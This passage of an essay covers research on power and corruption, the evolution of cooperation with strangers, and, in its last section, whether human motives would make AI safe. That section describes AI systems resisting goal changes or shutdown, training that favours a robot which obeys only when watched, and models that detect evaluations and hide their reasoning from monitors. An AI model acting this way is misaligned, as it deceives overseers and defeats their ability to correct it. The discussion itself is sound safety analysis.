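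These results are hard to reconcile with those of Bendahan and colleagues, who found that honesty gave no detectable protection, possibly because the Swiss leaders gained larger rewards for selfishness along with their power. People who feel powerful but face no new temptation may act more freely on their existing values. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, which people may have without controlling anything that others need.

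Much of the psychology of power has this limitation. Researchers have often used priming, in which participants recall or imagine having power over someone. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which more than half of the manipulations of power were of this kind. A participant who has just written about being in charge can easily guess what the study is about and behave as they think a powerful person would.

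Several well-known priming results have failed to replicate. In a 2006 study, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested that power makes people worse at taking another's perspective. A replication with almost 3,000 participants found practically no effect, and FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists it as failed. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, found no clear effect either.

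Standing in an expansive "power pose" is another way to make people feel powerful. Eva Ranehill's group repeated the original 42-person study with 200 people, according to the British Psychological Society. The poses made people say they felt more powerful, but did not change their hormone levels or willingness to take risks.

Khademi and colleagues compared priming with real control over how many lottery tickets other people received. Among their 1,632 participants, power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but not the risks they took with real money.

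If powerful people need others less, they should worry less about what others think of them. Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell tested this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, and found no such effect. In the first two, the priming meant to make participants feel more powerful did not do so. These results count against priming more than against the idea that power matters, because no participant had enough power to do without a good reputation.

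### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this as a natural experiment because the same man ruled two countries at the same time under very different constraints.

In Belgium, Leopold had to work with an elected parliament. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. He supported a large programme of road and railway building in 1886 and a law banning the employment of children under twelve in 1889. In the Congo, which he never visited, no parliament restrained him. His police force, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus commissions for the rubber it extracted through forced labour. Its men tortured and killed people who resisted or fell short of their quotas, and cut off hands as proof of how many rebels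 they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died, though this figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population.

Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast with selectorate theory, which he developed with three other political scientists. The theory assumes that all rulers want to stay in power and, once that is secure, to control as much money as they can. A ruler's winning coalition is the group of supporters he cannot do without. They come from the selectorate, the larger group of people who have a say in choosing the ruler.

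Suppose a ruler has 10 million francs to spend on keeping his supporters loyal. He can give a million each to ten supporters, but only ten francs each to a million, who would probably prefer a railway they can all use. A ruler who needs a small coalition therefore hands out private rewards, while one who needs a large coalition provides public services. If the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, the ruler can easily replace a disloyal supporter, so his supporters settle for less and he keeps the rest. On this account every ruler depends on other people to some extent, and even Leopold needed his hired gunmen in the Congo. He was so powerful there because he had to satisfy so few people.

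Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo was closer to his real character than his rule in Belgium. Leopold inherited the Belgian constitution and regretted that it limited his power, but he designed the government of the Congo himself.

Racism is an alternative explanation, which Bueno de Mesquita tests by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese soldier who took power in 1965 and ruled for 32 years. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, stole on an enormous scale and had many people killed, so a regime of this kind does not require a racist ruler. Racism may still have made Leopold's regime worse, since Bueno de Mesquita puts Mobutu's victims in the hundreds of thousands and Leopold's in the millions.

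The Belgian half of the comparison has a weakness too, because a constitutional king cannot pass laws alone. The reforms may reflect what parliament and the voters wanted more than how Leopold chose to behave. Selectorate theory is also disputed. Critics who reanalysed its statistical evidence found that coalition size often failed to predict what leaders did.

### Three explanations of abuse

Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt, which suggests that it changes people. But the powerful might also behave badly because power reveals what they were like all along, or because people who are inclined to abuse power are more likely to win it. The three explanations make different predictions:

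| Explanation | If random people receive power | If they lose it again | Before anyone has power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power changes people | They treat others worse, even where they have gained no new opportunity | They stay worse for a time | Future leaders resemble everybody else |
| Power reveals people | They use new opportunities as their earlier character would suggest | They behave as they did before | Future leaders resemble everybody else |
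| People inclined to abuse power win it | They behave no worse than before | Their behaviour does not change | Future leaders already behave worse |

Bendahan and colleagues think that power changes people by making it less painful to break a norm. Their results also fit the view that power reveals what people were already like. A leader might dislike breaking a rule as much as losing 100 points. He would refuse a selfish option that gained him 50 points and accept one that gained him 150, with no change in his conscience. Leopold's case fits this view too, since he showed restraint in some matters and acted selfishly in others during the same years.

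There is some evidence that power changes people's character. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found that leaders with power over more followers reasoned about moral issues in a less principled way. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita report in *Political Life Cycles* that national leaders tend to provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, and that private rewards make up a larger share of the benefits they hand out. Power may be gradually corrupting these leaders, but selectorate theory can explain the pattern without any change of character. A new ruler has to please people until his position is secure, and can then do what he wanted to do from the start.

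The best evidence that the wrong people win power comes from Kim and Guinote's *Cheating at the Top* (2021). In one of its five studies, 179 employees reported the total of five throws of a virtual die. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, and anyone who claimed at least 14 qualified for well-paid extra work. About 35 per cent lied. Employees with more power at work lied more often, but they were also more dominant, meaning more forceful in getting their way. Taking dominance into account lowered the estimate for power only from 0.36 to 0.30, so dominance explained little of the link between power and lying, although the link was no longer statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that dominance predicted dishonesty more consistently across the studies than power did, including in experiments where Kim and Guinote assigned power at random.

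More than one explanation may be true of the same ruler. An ambitious bully may reach the top, find that nobody can stop him, and become worse after years of flattery. To test whether power changes a leader or only reveals what he was already like, Bendahan and colleagues propose giving him more followers and options while leaving his dealings with his first follower unchanged. If he then treats that follower worse, a larger temptation cannot be the reason. To test whether the wrong people win power, researchers could measure candidates' honesty before an election and compare it with that of people who never stood. They could then follow the narrow winners and narrow losers to see whether holding office made any further difference.

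Even when power does not corrupt a ruler, good motives may not prevent harm. A ruler who answers to nobody can persist with a disastrous policy out of conviction as well as greed. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao Zedong wanted to help the poor, yet Mao's Great Leap Forward caused immense hardship.

All the laboratory evidence concerns very small amounts of power. In the longer experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, a leader could take at most $1.20 from any one follower in a round, and could gain at most $3 by doing so. Extrapolating from such sums is risky, because employees in the lost wallet experiment became more honest as the amount of money rose. The leaders were also anonymous, so they had secrecy as well as power, whereas a ruler's subjects usually know who is responsible. Nor could the leaders prolong the game, punish a follower who complained or dismiss the experimenter, but Mobutu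 had 32 years in which he could do the equivalent of all three.

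## Why unrewarded helping could evolve

A traveller who tips a waiter in a city she will never revisit gives money away and gets nothing in return. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* uses this example to introduce an evolutionary puzzle. If people inherit a willingness to give like this, those who have it give up resources that others keep. They should therefore leave fewer descendants, and the trait should disappear over many generations.

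Suppose half of a population each give up 1 unit so that someone chosen at random gets 3. Everyone then receives 1.5 units on average, so helpers end up with 0.5 and non-helpers with 1.5. If people who end up with more have more children, the share of helpers falls in every generation until none are left. Yet everyone would end up with 2 units if they all helped, and with nothing if no one did. Rand and Nowak argue in *Human cooperation* that helping can spread only if the pattern of who meets whom, or who competes with whom, directs the benefits back to helpers. Helping relatives meets this condition because they share the helper's genes, but it does not explain the tip.

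As with parental care, the reason selection favoured the disposition to help need not be the traveller's reason for leaving the tip. Researchers who disagree about how the disposition evolved agree on this. In *Strong reciprocity and the roots of human morality*, Gintis, Henrich and colleagues (2008) argue that ethical behaviour increased people's fitness but need not be a means to personal gain. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) trace generosity to the benefits of repeated dealings, but still think it may be "a bedrock feature of human nature".

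### Competition between groups

Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and Ernst Fehr set out the theory of strong reciprocity, the willingness to reward and punish others at a loss to oneself, in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (2003). *The nature of human altruism*, by Fehr and Fischbacher, describes an experiment that separates this motive from the wish for a good reputation. Players could help someone who could never help them back. Those who could gain a reputation by helping helped 74 per cent of the time, and those who could not helped 37 per cent of the time. On this reading, strong reciprocity explains the 37 per cent, and a wish for reputation explains most of the rest.

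Advocates of the theory explain the evolution of strong reciprocity by competition between groups, an idea that goes back to Darwin. Take two groups of 100 people, with the same costs and benefits as before, in which people help only members of their own group:

| | Each helper earns | Each non-helper earns |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 90 helpers | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Group with 10 helpers | −0.7 | 0.3 |
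| Average over both groups | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Helpers earn less than non-helpers in each group, but more on average, because most of them live among other helpers. If people then move around until both groups are half helpers, helpers earn 0.5 and non-helpers 1.5 again. In this example, helpers earn more on average only if more than a third of the variation in helping lies between the groups (the cost of helping, 1, divided by the benefit, 3). Genetic differences between human groups are unlikely to be that large, because people have always married into other groups. According to Raihani and Bshary, this is why the theory's advocates turned from genes to culture.

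Cultural differences between groups can survive migration if newcomers adopt local customs. Customs can also sustain themselves. Where everyone shares food and shuns those who don't, a selfish person does badly, so sharing is no longer a sacrifice. But a group can also settle into a custom of not sharing. Competition between groups can then favour those with the better custom, without having to overcome a constant disadvantage to helpers within each group. People who readily learn and follow local rules also do better than people who don't, so selection gives humans what Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, calls a norm psychology. A person who has acquired a norm of helping this way may also follow it in an anonymous game.

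*The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) reports simulations in which strong reciprocators who were rare at first usually spread, under assumptions meant to resemble human life in the 100,000 years before farming. The main evidence from living people is that behaviour in economic games differs greatly between societies. Zefferman cites research by Joseph Henrich and others in which a society's involvement in markets and how much its members gain by cooperating in daily life predicted behaviour much better than individual characteristics did.

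Raihani and Bshary collect several objections to the theory. Later studies found that communities within one culture can differ as much as whole cultures do, because of local ecology and population. People do not copy their neighbours blindly, and in some models a tendency to conform makes helping less likely to evolve. The theory also predicts that people will help members of their own group, but participants in an anonymous game often know nothing about their partner. For most of human history, a person one would never meet again was probably an outsider. This last objection is weaker for experiments in which all the players are students at the same university, since they have good reason to see one another as one group.

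### Cooperation as a mistake

The rival account is that the disposition evolved among people who met repeatedly and in view of others, and that it misfires in anonymous one-shot encounters. Our ancestors lived in small groups where a kindness was usually returned, either by the person who received it or by someone who heard of it, so they had little need to recognise encounters where it would not be. Supporters compare this to other tendencies that suited an earlier environment, such as an appetite for sugar and fat, or fearing snakes more than cars. Critics call this account the big mistake hypothesis, and a more neutral name is the mismatch hypothesis.

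The simplest form of this explanation has two weaknesses. Hunter-gatherers probably met strangers, for instance when trading or fighting, and people today clearly notice whether an encounter has a future. Fehr and Fischbacher had responders play ten ultimatum games, each with a new proposer. In one condition, proposers could see which offers a responder had rejected before, so responders could gain by looking tough. Of 94 responders, 82 per cent demanded more in this condition than when their past was hidden, and the average minimum they would accept rose from about 3 to over 4 units out of 10. People who could not tell the two situations apart would have demanded the same in both.

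But people may notice the difference between public and private situations without fully adjusting to it, giving less in private but still more than privacy warrants. A better version of the account therefore replaces the claim that people cannot recognise one-shot encounters with the weaker claim that they can never be certain an encounter is one-shot.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, give the example of a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at an airport. The next day she has a job interview, and he turns out to be the head of the department. Suppose that wrongly treating a lasting relationship as one-shot forfeits 50 units, while wrongly cooperating once costs 5. If p is the probability that she will never see him again, sharing the taxi pays when

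(1 − p) × 50 > p × 5, or p < 50/55 ≈ 91 per cent.

If p is 80 per cent, sharing saves her an expected 10 units and loses her an expected 4. She should share even though she believes, correctly, that they will probably never meet again. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) observe in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile* that this requires no distorted view of the odds.

### The model of Delton and colleagues

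Delton and colleagues tested this reasoning by simulating evolution in a population of 500 agents. In each generation the computer paired the agents at random and assigned each pair to either a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or a series of rounds. An agent that cooperated gave up 1 unit to provide its partner with 1.5 to 10 units. Pairs assigned to a series played between 2 and 100 rounds on average, depending on the simulation.

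Agents did not know which kind of pair they were in. Each saw a number that tended to be higher in lasting pairs, but the two ranges overlapped, so a low number was never conclusive. The agent calculated which kind was more likely from this number and the known frequency of one-shot pairs. An inherited trait set its probability of cooperating when it believed the encounter was one-shot. Agents that cooperated played tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. The others defected in every round.

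Agents reproduced in proportion to their earnings, and their offspring inherited the trait with occasional small mutations. In the first generation, the probability of cooperating in a supposed one-shot encounter was close to zero. If defection were the best policy in such encounters, that probability should have stayed near zero for all 10,000 generations.

Cooperation by agents that believed an encounter was one-shot rose steeply in most simulations. In one set, half the pairs were one-shot, cooperating gave the partner 3 units, and the belief that an encounter was one-shot was wrong only 16 per cent of the time. Agents with that belief still evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time when lasting pairs averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. When the belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, they cooperated 47 per cent of the time with an average of ten rounds.

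Delton and colleagues also derive a condition for when cooperation pays, which can be rearranged as

r × q × (b − c) × n > c.

Here r is the chance that an encounter believed to be one-shot will last, q is the chance that the partner cooperates if it does, b and c are the benefit and cost of cooperating in a round, and n is the average number of rounds after the first. With r = 0.16, b = 3, c = 1 and an average of five rounds (n = 4), the left side is 0.16 × q × 2 × 4 = 1.28q. Cooperating therefore brings a net gain if q is above 78 per cent. At the start of the simulation, 84 per cent of agents in lasting pairs recognised that the pairing would last and cooperated, so the trait had an advantage from the first generation.

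Agents cooperated against their own beliefs partly because those beliefs were coarse. An agent that thought an encounter 51 per cent likely to be one-shot acted exactly like one that was 99 per cent sure. In a second set of simulations, agents evolved a threshold for how much evidence they needed before they defected. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of lasting ones, which implies that they switched to defection once the chance of a one-shot encounter passed about 92 per cent. A double-blind experiment with an unknown partner should often make people at least that sure. Under this version of the model, participants would keep their money if they fully believed what the experimenter told them, and those who gave would be the ones who still had doubts.

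### Forgiveness and second chances

Cooperating benefits agents in the model because defecting in the first round rules out cooperation later. An agent that defects in the first round must keep defecting, and tit for tat always retaliates. Zefferman reran the simulations with more flexible agents. Some defected in the first round, then cooperated if the relationship continued. Others forgave a single defection. One-shot cooperation almost disappeared under all 750 combinations of settings, and agents defected in the first round even when they had strong evidence that the relationship would last. This happened because an agent whose partner forgives one defection benefits from withholding the first favour and loses nothing afterwards.

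Delton and Krasnow reply that this result agrees with their theory. They claim that people cooperate in one-shot encounters because they could lose a lot by starting a lasting relationship badly. Zefferman's forgiving agents lose nothing by a bad start, so the theory gives them no reason to cooperate in such encounters. Delton and Krasnow add that they assumed reciprocity already existed and did not try to explain its origin. Their reasoning is sound, but it makes the theory depend on how often, among real people, a first refusal ends a relationship that would otherwise have flourished. The simulations cannot establish this, and people may well forgive a first refusal. Raihani and Bshary likewise think that experiments on forgiveness will have to settle the question.

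Zimmermann and Efferson noted that the model also prevents agents from revising their behaviour as they learn how long a relationship is likely to last. In life, a traveller who declines to share a taxi with a stranger can still offer to buy him coffee when he turns up at the interview. When agents in the model can make such revisions, one-shot cooperation again fails to evolve reliably.

### Other ways in which helping strangers could pay

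Raihani and Bshary suggest several ways unrewarded helping could evolve without competition between groups or people misjudging how long an encounter will last. People may be unsure whether anyone is watching. Being seen to refuse help could do them serious harm, especially once gossip spreads, while helping unseen often takes little effort. A small favour may also be a way to look for partners. Someone who holds a door open or helps with a heavy bag loses little and can learn from the response whether the other person is worth knowing. This works only if people can leave a partner who takes advantage of them.

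Some helping may benefit the helper even if the two people never meet again. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift that either can clear. Suppose each gains 10 units from getting home and loses 4 by shovelling, whether or not the other driver helps. If one driver shovels 60 per cent of the time, the other can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 units by waiting and 10 − 4 = 6 units by shovelling. Neither choice is better, so a population in which people shovel 60 per cent of the time is stable. People used to such situations may carry the habit of contributing something into public goods games, where contributing always loses money.

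These explanations can each be true in different situations. Charles Efferson, Ernst Fehr and colleagues argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that the two main ones, repeated interaction and competition between groups, depend on each other. They simulated players who chose how much to send each other, with every transfer doubled. When pairs met repeatedly but groups did not compete, generous strategies spread and then collapsed, because players drifted into forms of generosity that others could exploit by answering small transfers with slightly larger ones and large transfers with smaller ones. Competition between groups without repeated meetings sustained cooperation only under narrow conditions, including low migration. Together, the two produced lasting cooperation within groups under many conditions, though not all. Differences between groups made up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the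 variation in strategies, which was enough because competition only had to protect a form of cooperation that already benefited the individuals who practised it.

Efferson and colleagues tested the combined model's predictions in a one-shot game with members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, and found the pattern it predicts. The 73 people who moved first sent much more to partners from their own group, though a selfish person might do the same if he expected his own group to repay him. The behaviour of the 70 who moved second is more informative, because they had nothing to gain by returning anything. They tended to return more than they received from their own group and less than they received from the other group. This is good evidence that one-shot cooperation favours the in-group, but a single experiment in one region can't show how that preference evolved.

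### Does reflection make people selfish?

If one-shot cooperation is a habit formed in repeated dealings, people might abandon it when they think it over. Rand and Nowak hold a version of this view, close to the social heuristics hypothesis, in which people learn the habit during their own lives.

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more, and that forcing people to hurry made them more generous. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication from 21 laboratories, which found practically no difference between people told to hurry and people told to wait. An effect appeared only when they excluded people who missed the time limit. That comparison is unreliable because people who need longer to decide may also be less generous or more confused.

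In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Ozan Isler and colleagues tested the idea again with 3,653 participants. Some played the usual game, in which each of four players could contribute up to 10 tokens to a common pot. Others played a version in which the pot started with 40 tokens and each player could take out up to 10. The choices are financially identical, but players cooperate by giving in the first version and by limiting what they take in the second.

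A ten-second deadline made no difference. In a second study, people with a five-second deadline put or left an average of 6.20 tokens in the pot, compared with 6.50 for people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Reflection thus made people slightly more cooperative, but only in the game where they could take tokens from the pot. In the ordinary game the averages were the same, though the share who contributed nothing rose from 0.8 per cent under pressure to 4.8 per cent after a delay. Isler and colleagues conclude that intuition has small effects that depend on the situation, and that most one-shot cooperation happens because people prefer to cooperate when they expect others to.

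These experiments are evidence against the idea that one-shot cooperation is a mistake people would correct if they thought for a moment. They are weaker evidence about how the disposition to cooperate evolved. An inherited tendency to treat strangers as possible future partners, or a norm learned in childhood, could influence slow decisions as much as fast ones. Ten seconds is also little time to overcome lifelong habits.

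### A life among strangers

The accounts differ more clearly over what would happen to people who spent decades without observers or repeated contact:

| Where the disposition comes from | The same people after decades | Children raised there |
|---|---|---|
| Norms that spread through competition between groups | Keep helping while the people around them follow the norm | Learn whatever norm now prevails |
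| An inherited tendency shaped by repeated encounters | Stay fairly generous, especially at first meetings | Inherit the same tendency |
| A habit learned because helping usually pays | Help less as they find that it brings no return | Never form the habit |

An inherited tendency would also weaken over many generations. In the simulations where agents evolved a threshold, the proportion of one-shot encounters affected cooperation more than any other setting did.

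The diplomats in New York left more parking tickets unpaid the longer they stayed without enforcement, which fits a learned habit or a shift to local norms better than a fixed inherited tendency. But the effects of an inherited tendency could also change with experience. The agents in Delton and colleagues' main simulations knew from birth how common one-shot encounters were, whereas a person has to learn it. Someone who moved from a village to a city of strangers might still weigh a possible loss of 50 units against a saving of 5, yet stop helping once experience had convinced him that he would never again meet more than 91 per cent of the people he encountered.

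## Does the evidence make human values a safe target for AI?

Many researchers want to align powerful AI systems with human values, but the phrase covers two different proposals. One is to build AI with human-like motives, such as pride, sympathy and a sense of fairness. The other is to build AI that serves human interests, aiming at people's good or their considered wishes, whether or not its own motives resemble theirs. A guide dog serves its owner's interests without having many human motives, while Leopold II did great harm to the people of the Congo with motives that were entirely human.

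An AI that serves human motives differs from one that shares them, even when the motives are harmless. Suppose a woman wants to run the company she works for. An AI that serves her helps her get the job, whereas an AI that shares her ambition wants the job for itself. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, make a similar distinction between AIs that do what we want and AIs that act as if they wanted what we want. They say the usual proposals are meant to produce the first kind.

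How people behave in secret, or with power over others, is direct evidence about an AI with human-like motives, because it might behave the same way. It is weak evidence about an AI that serves human interests, which would have no wish to keep the $10 in a dictator game. But the second kind of AI has to learn what people want, and people choose differently when they are watched. The effect of human selfishness on this AI therefore depends on whose wishes it learns and how it learns them.

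### The case for human-like motives

The hope that human-like motives would make an AI safe depends on three claims:

1. Most people follow norms because of inner motives, and would follow many of them without rewards or penalties.
2. Those motives would still restrain someone who had great power and did not need other people.
3. Training would give an AI the motives themselves, and not merely a wish to be seen complying.

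The hope fails if any of these claims is false. If someone thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely given that the earlier ones are true, they should put the chance that all three are true at only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The human evidence supports the claim about inner motives, but suggests that their strength depends heavily on the situation. Many of the Zurich students reported their die rolls honestly, and half the households in Tilburg returned a stranger's money. But most of the Bavarian church members underpaid their tax, and few participants in List's dictator game gave anything when they could also take money.

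A developer who wanted to give a machine these inner motives would also have to know what they consist of.

### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, proposed an answer in November and December 2025. He describes the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. People are born finding some things rewarding, such as eating when hungry, and others unpleasant, such as pain. Byrnes thinks there are dozens of these innate drives and one of them, which he calls Approval Reward, explains much of human morality.

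Suppose a boy shows a drawing to an older sister he admires. He feels good if she looks pleased with him and bad if she looks scornful. The reaction is strongest when she is in front of him and paying attention. But it spreads to similar situations, so he feels a weaker pleasure when he only imagines her seeing the drawing. Byrnes would not be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

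On this account, people take pride in following rules when they are alone because they imagine the approval of people they admire. A woman who finds a wallet on an empty street may know that nobody will ever learn what she did with it. That knowledge doesn't stop the feeling, just as knowing that a spider can't escape a sealed box doesn't immediately calm someone sitting on the box. Byrnes adds that the push towards honesty may be very small in such cases, and he is confident of this effect only in the short term.

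Approval Reward also shapes which of their desires people endorse. Someone whose friends admire readers will think of reading as what she really wants to do, and blame restlessness when she goes for a walk instead. If her friends admired walkers, she would blame laziness when she stayed in with a book.

Byrnes thinks this matters a great deal for AI. People usually accept that their values will change as they get older, because they endorse whatever desires their friends and heroes would admire, and those may change too. A machine without Approval Reward would not have this reason to accept change. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that goal, since it might otherwise stop before finding a cure. It would therefore tend to resist any change to its goals, even one meant to correct its designers' mistake. Similarly, most people trying to help somebody will try another way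 if the person dislikes what they are doing. Byrnes attributes this to Approval Reward and would not expect it from a machine without that drive.

If Byrnes is right, self-image is largely an imagined reputation. This fits several of the experiments. People who avoid learning how their choice affects someone else can go on imagining that others would approve of it. The mirror in Batson's experiment seems to have made students toss their coins fairly, perhaps because it made them picture how they looked to other people.

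The results from pictures of watching eyes fit Byrnes's theory less well. If just imagining an observer is rewarding, a pair of eyes on a screen should increase giving, but it does not reliably do so. Byrnes could reply that people already imagine observers so often that a picture adds nothing. That reply is reasonable, but it shows how easily the theory can fit any result. He also says that people who defy the norms around them are almost always following the norms of others they admire more.

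The brain circuit he suggests is also hypothetical, because neuroscientists have not identified the cells. Byrnes's explanation of sociopathy may be easier to test. He thinks sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward because their bodies react weakly to other people. If so, people whose heart rate and sweating hardly change when someone looks at them should also be less honest when nobody can find out.

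### How many people have the motive?

Byrnes estimates that about 99 per cent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. He cites no measurement for this figure. The nearest evidence from earlier experiments is the die game, in which at most 22 per cent of the Zurich students would have claimed the maximum whatever they rolled. Many of those students presumably follow other norms that they care about more.

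The experiments rule out that 99 per cent of people have an inner motive to follow norms that is strong enough to outweigh a few francs, though 99 per cent could still have some such motive. For AI safety, the strength of the motive matters at least as much as its existence, because an AI might face far greater temptations.

The remaining 1 per cent would also matter more among AIs. If a country appoints 100 judges at random, about one of them will be a sociopath, and the other 99 can try to keep him in check. If it uses 100 copies of a single AI, they all have the same character. If that character were drawn at random from the human population, there would be a 1 per cent chance that every judge was a sociopath.

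### Would human motives survive great power?

The experiments on power are not reassuring, since leaders who gained power over followers took more from them, though they also had more to gain. Byrnes's account suggests why approval might restrain powerful people less. Disapproval hurts only if it comes from someone who seems to matter, so a person can escape it by ignoring the critic, treating him as an enemy or a nobody, or believing that the critic secretly approves.

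Most people can seek out those who approve of them only up to a point, because they cannot choose all their colleagues and neighbours, but a ruler can choose almost everyone he meets. Byrnes points out that Approval Reward leads powerful people to surround themselves with flatterers, and makes the people around them eager to flatter. Approval Reward may therefore make a ruler vain, even though it makes an employee considerate.

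An AI might also escape disapproval by tricking people into approving of it, or by altering its own workings so that it felt approval without earning any. People find this hard because others notice the deception and they cannot rewrite their own brains. When a reader raised this worry, Byrnes agreed, saying he had strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI but knew of no proof that it could not.

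Some writers on AI safety are more pessimistic. They think human restraint comes less from people's brains than from the need to deal with others of similar power, so it disappears when one side no longer needs the other. Their best example is how people treat animals, which cannot bargain or retaliate. Someone who would never cheat a neighbour may buy meat from animals that lived in miserable conditions.

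This view is too simple as an account of people. They also look after babies and give money to strangers in secret, so dependence on others cannot be the only thing that restrains them. But the treatment of animals shows that kindness towards equals need not extend to the powerless, and people might be as powerless next to a very advanced AI as animals are next to us. Researchers could study this in simulations by training agents to cooperate, giving some far more computing power than the others, and checking whether the stronger ones kept cooperating.

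### Self-interest and unfamiliar situations

Many human motives have nothing to do with kindness. Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, argues that this alone makes human motives dangerous in a powerful AI. Any evolved creature has a survival instinct and interests of its own. People can ally with such a creature while the two sides are roughly equal, but they can't make it care only about them. If it becomes much more capable than people, it can outwit them, and the best they could hope for would be to live as its domesticated animals.

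Dearnaley therefore wants an AI that values people's well-being and looks after itself only when that helps them. He compares it to the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants to be eaten. Such an animal would never evolve, but engineers might be able to build a machine with similar priorities.

His argument does not require people to be egoists. The students who offered to take Elaine's electric shocks seem to have cared about her for her own sake, and they surely had a survival instinct too. A machine with both motives might almost always be kind and still refuse to let anyone switch it off. People do not blame one another for protecting their own lives, because they think everyone has a right to stay alive. In an AI, the same instinct could prevent its makers from correcting a serious fault.

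The talking cow makes many people uneasy, perhaps with good reason. Dearnaley thinks an AI of this kind would have no claim to moral consideration, partly because it did not evolve and would turn down any rights people offered it. Dale and Saad are less certain, noting that some AI systems might have rights and that designers might violate those rights by shaping the systems' values.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raises a different worry, which applies even to people who mean well. Machine-learning systems often fail when they meet something unlike the examples they learned from, and Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. Dai calls the resulting dangers "human safety problems". For example, someone playing a game on an immensely powerful computer might discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player would have to decide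 whether it is acceptable to turn the computer off, and whether he owes the creatures a better world. Instinct and custom have not prepared him for these questions, and a very powerful being could face similar ones every day.

Other researchers think instinct can protect people from bad reasoning. A man whose theory of society implies he should kill an entire class of people may hold back because it feels wrong. Dai agrees that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but doubts that either is reliable far from familiar conditions.

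Nobody has measured how serious this problem is, and Dai has asked for empirical evidence on it. Modern life provides some. Many employees around the world, including hotel receptionists, tried to return lost wallets to strangers, although our distant ancestors had no such jobs. Human norms can evidently carry over to conditions very different from those in which they arose. But people had many generations to adjust to cities and money, and could copy neighbours who had already adjusted. An AI that gained great power within a few years would have neither advantage.

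### Would training give an AI the motives themselves?

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to follow safety rules and secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it doing so. Byrnes argues that the robot would learn something like a desire for her to notice it following the rules, rather than pride in safety, and that it would be willing to deceive her.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Say the robot gets 10 points for a job it does by the rules. When it breaks them to finish faster, it gets 12 points if the trainer isn't watching and none if she is. She watches half the jobs. A robot that always follows the rules averages 10 points per job, while one that follows them only when she is watching averages (10 + 12) ÷ 2 = 11. Training that strengthens whatever earns more points will therefore favour the robot that only looks obedient.

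Parents also praise and scold only what they notice, but most children do not become as calculating as this robot. Byrnes's explanation is that the reward in most reinforcement learning depends only on what a system does and what happens as a result, while Approval Reward also responds to thoughts. A child may therefore feel ashamed while he is still planning to steal a biscuit.

Byrnes doubts that future AI systems will have anything like Approval Reward by default. Systems built mainly by reinforcement learning will have it only if somebody deliberately writes it in, and nobody knows how to, because scientists do not understand the human drive in enough detail. Even a good copy might work differently in a machine that did not grow up in a human body among other people. Developers might also leave it out for fear of falling behind competitors.

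Large language models are a different case, because they first learn by predicting human writing. Byrnes agrees that they show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, presumably because they imitate us. He takes no position on whether this behaviour would last as they became more capable, since he does not expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence. But the most capable AI systems today are language models, so the question he sets aside may be the more important one.

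Imitation could in principle give a system human motives without rewarding it for appearances, but it would not select only the good ones. Dearnaley points out that human writing is full of people protecting themselves and pursuing their own interests, and that a model trained to imitate people can imitate this too. Developers then train the model further to be helpful and honest, and much of that training rewards answers that someone has judged good. This may strengthen real honesty or only the appearance of honesty to the judge.

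### AI systems that suspect a test

Developers can try to tell the two apart by testing a model when it seems to be unobserved. Such a test resembles a double-blind dictator game, and it fails if the model detects that it is being watched.

Such tests currently help keep AI safe. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that safety increasingly depends on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In a separate report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute found that the most advanced models were getting harder to oversee. These models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In one test, a recent model considered in nearly every case that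 its alignment might be under evaluation.

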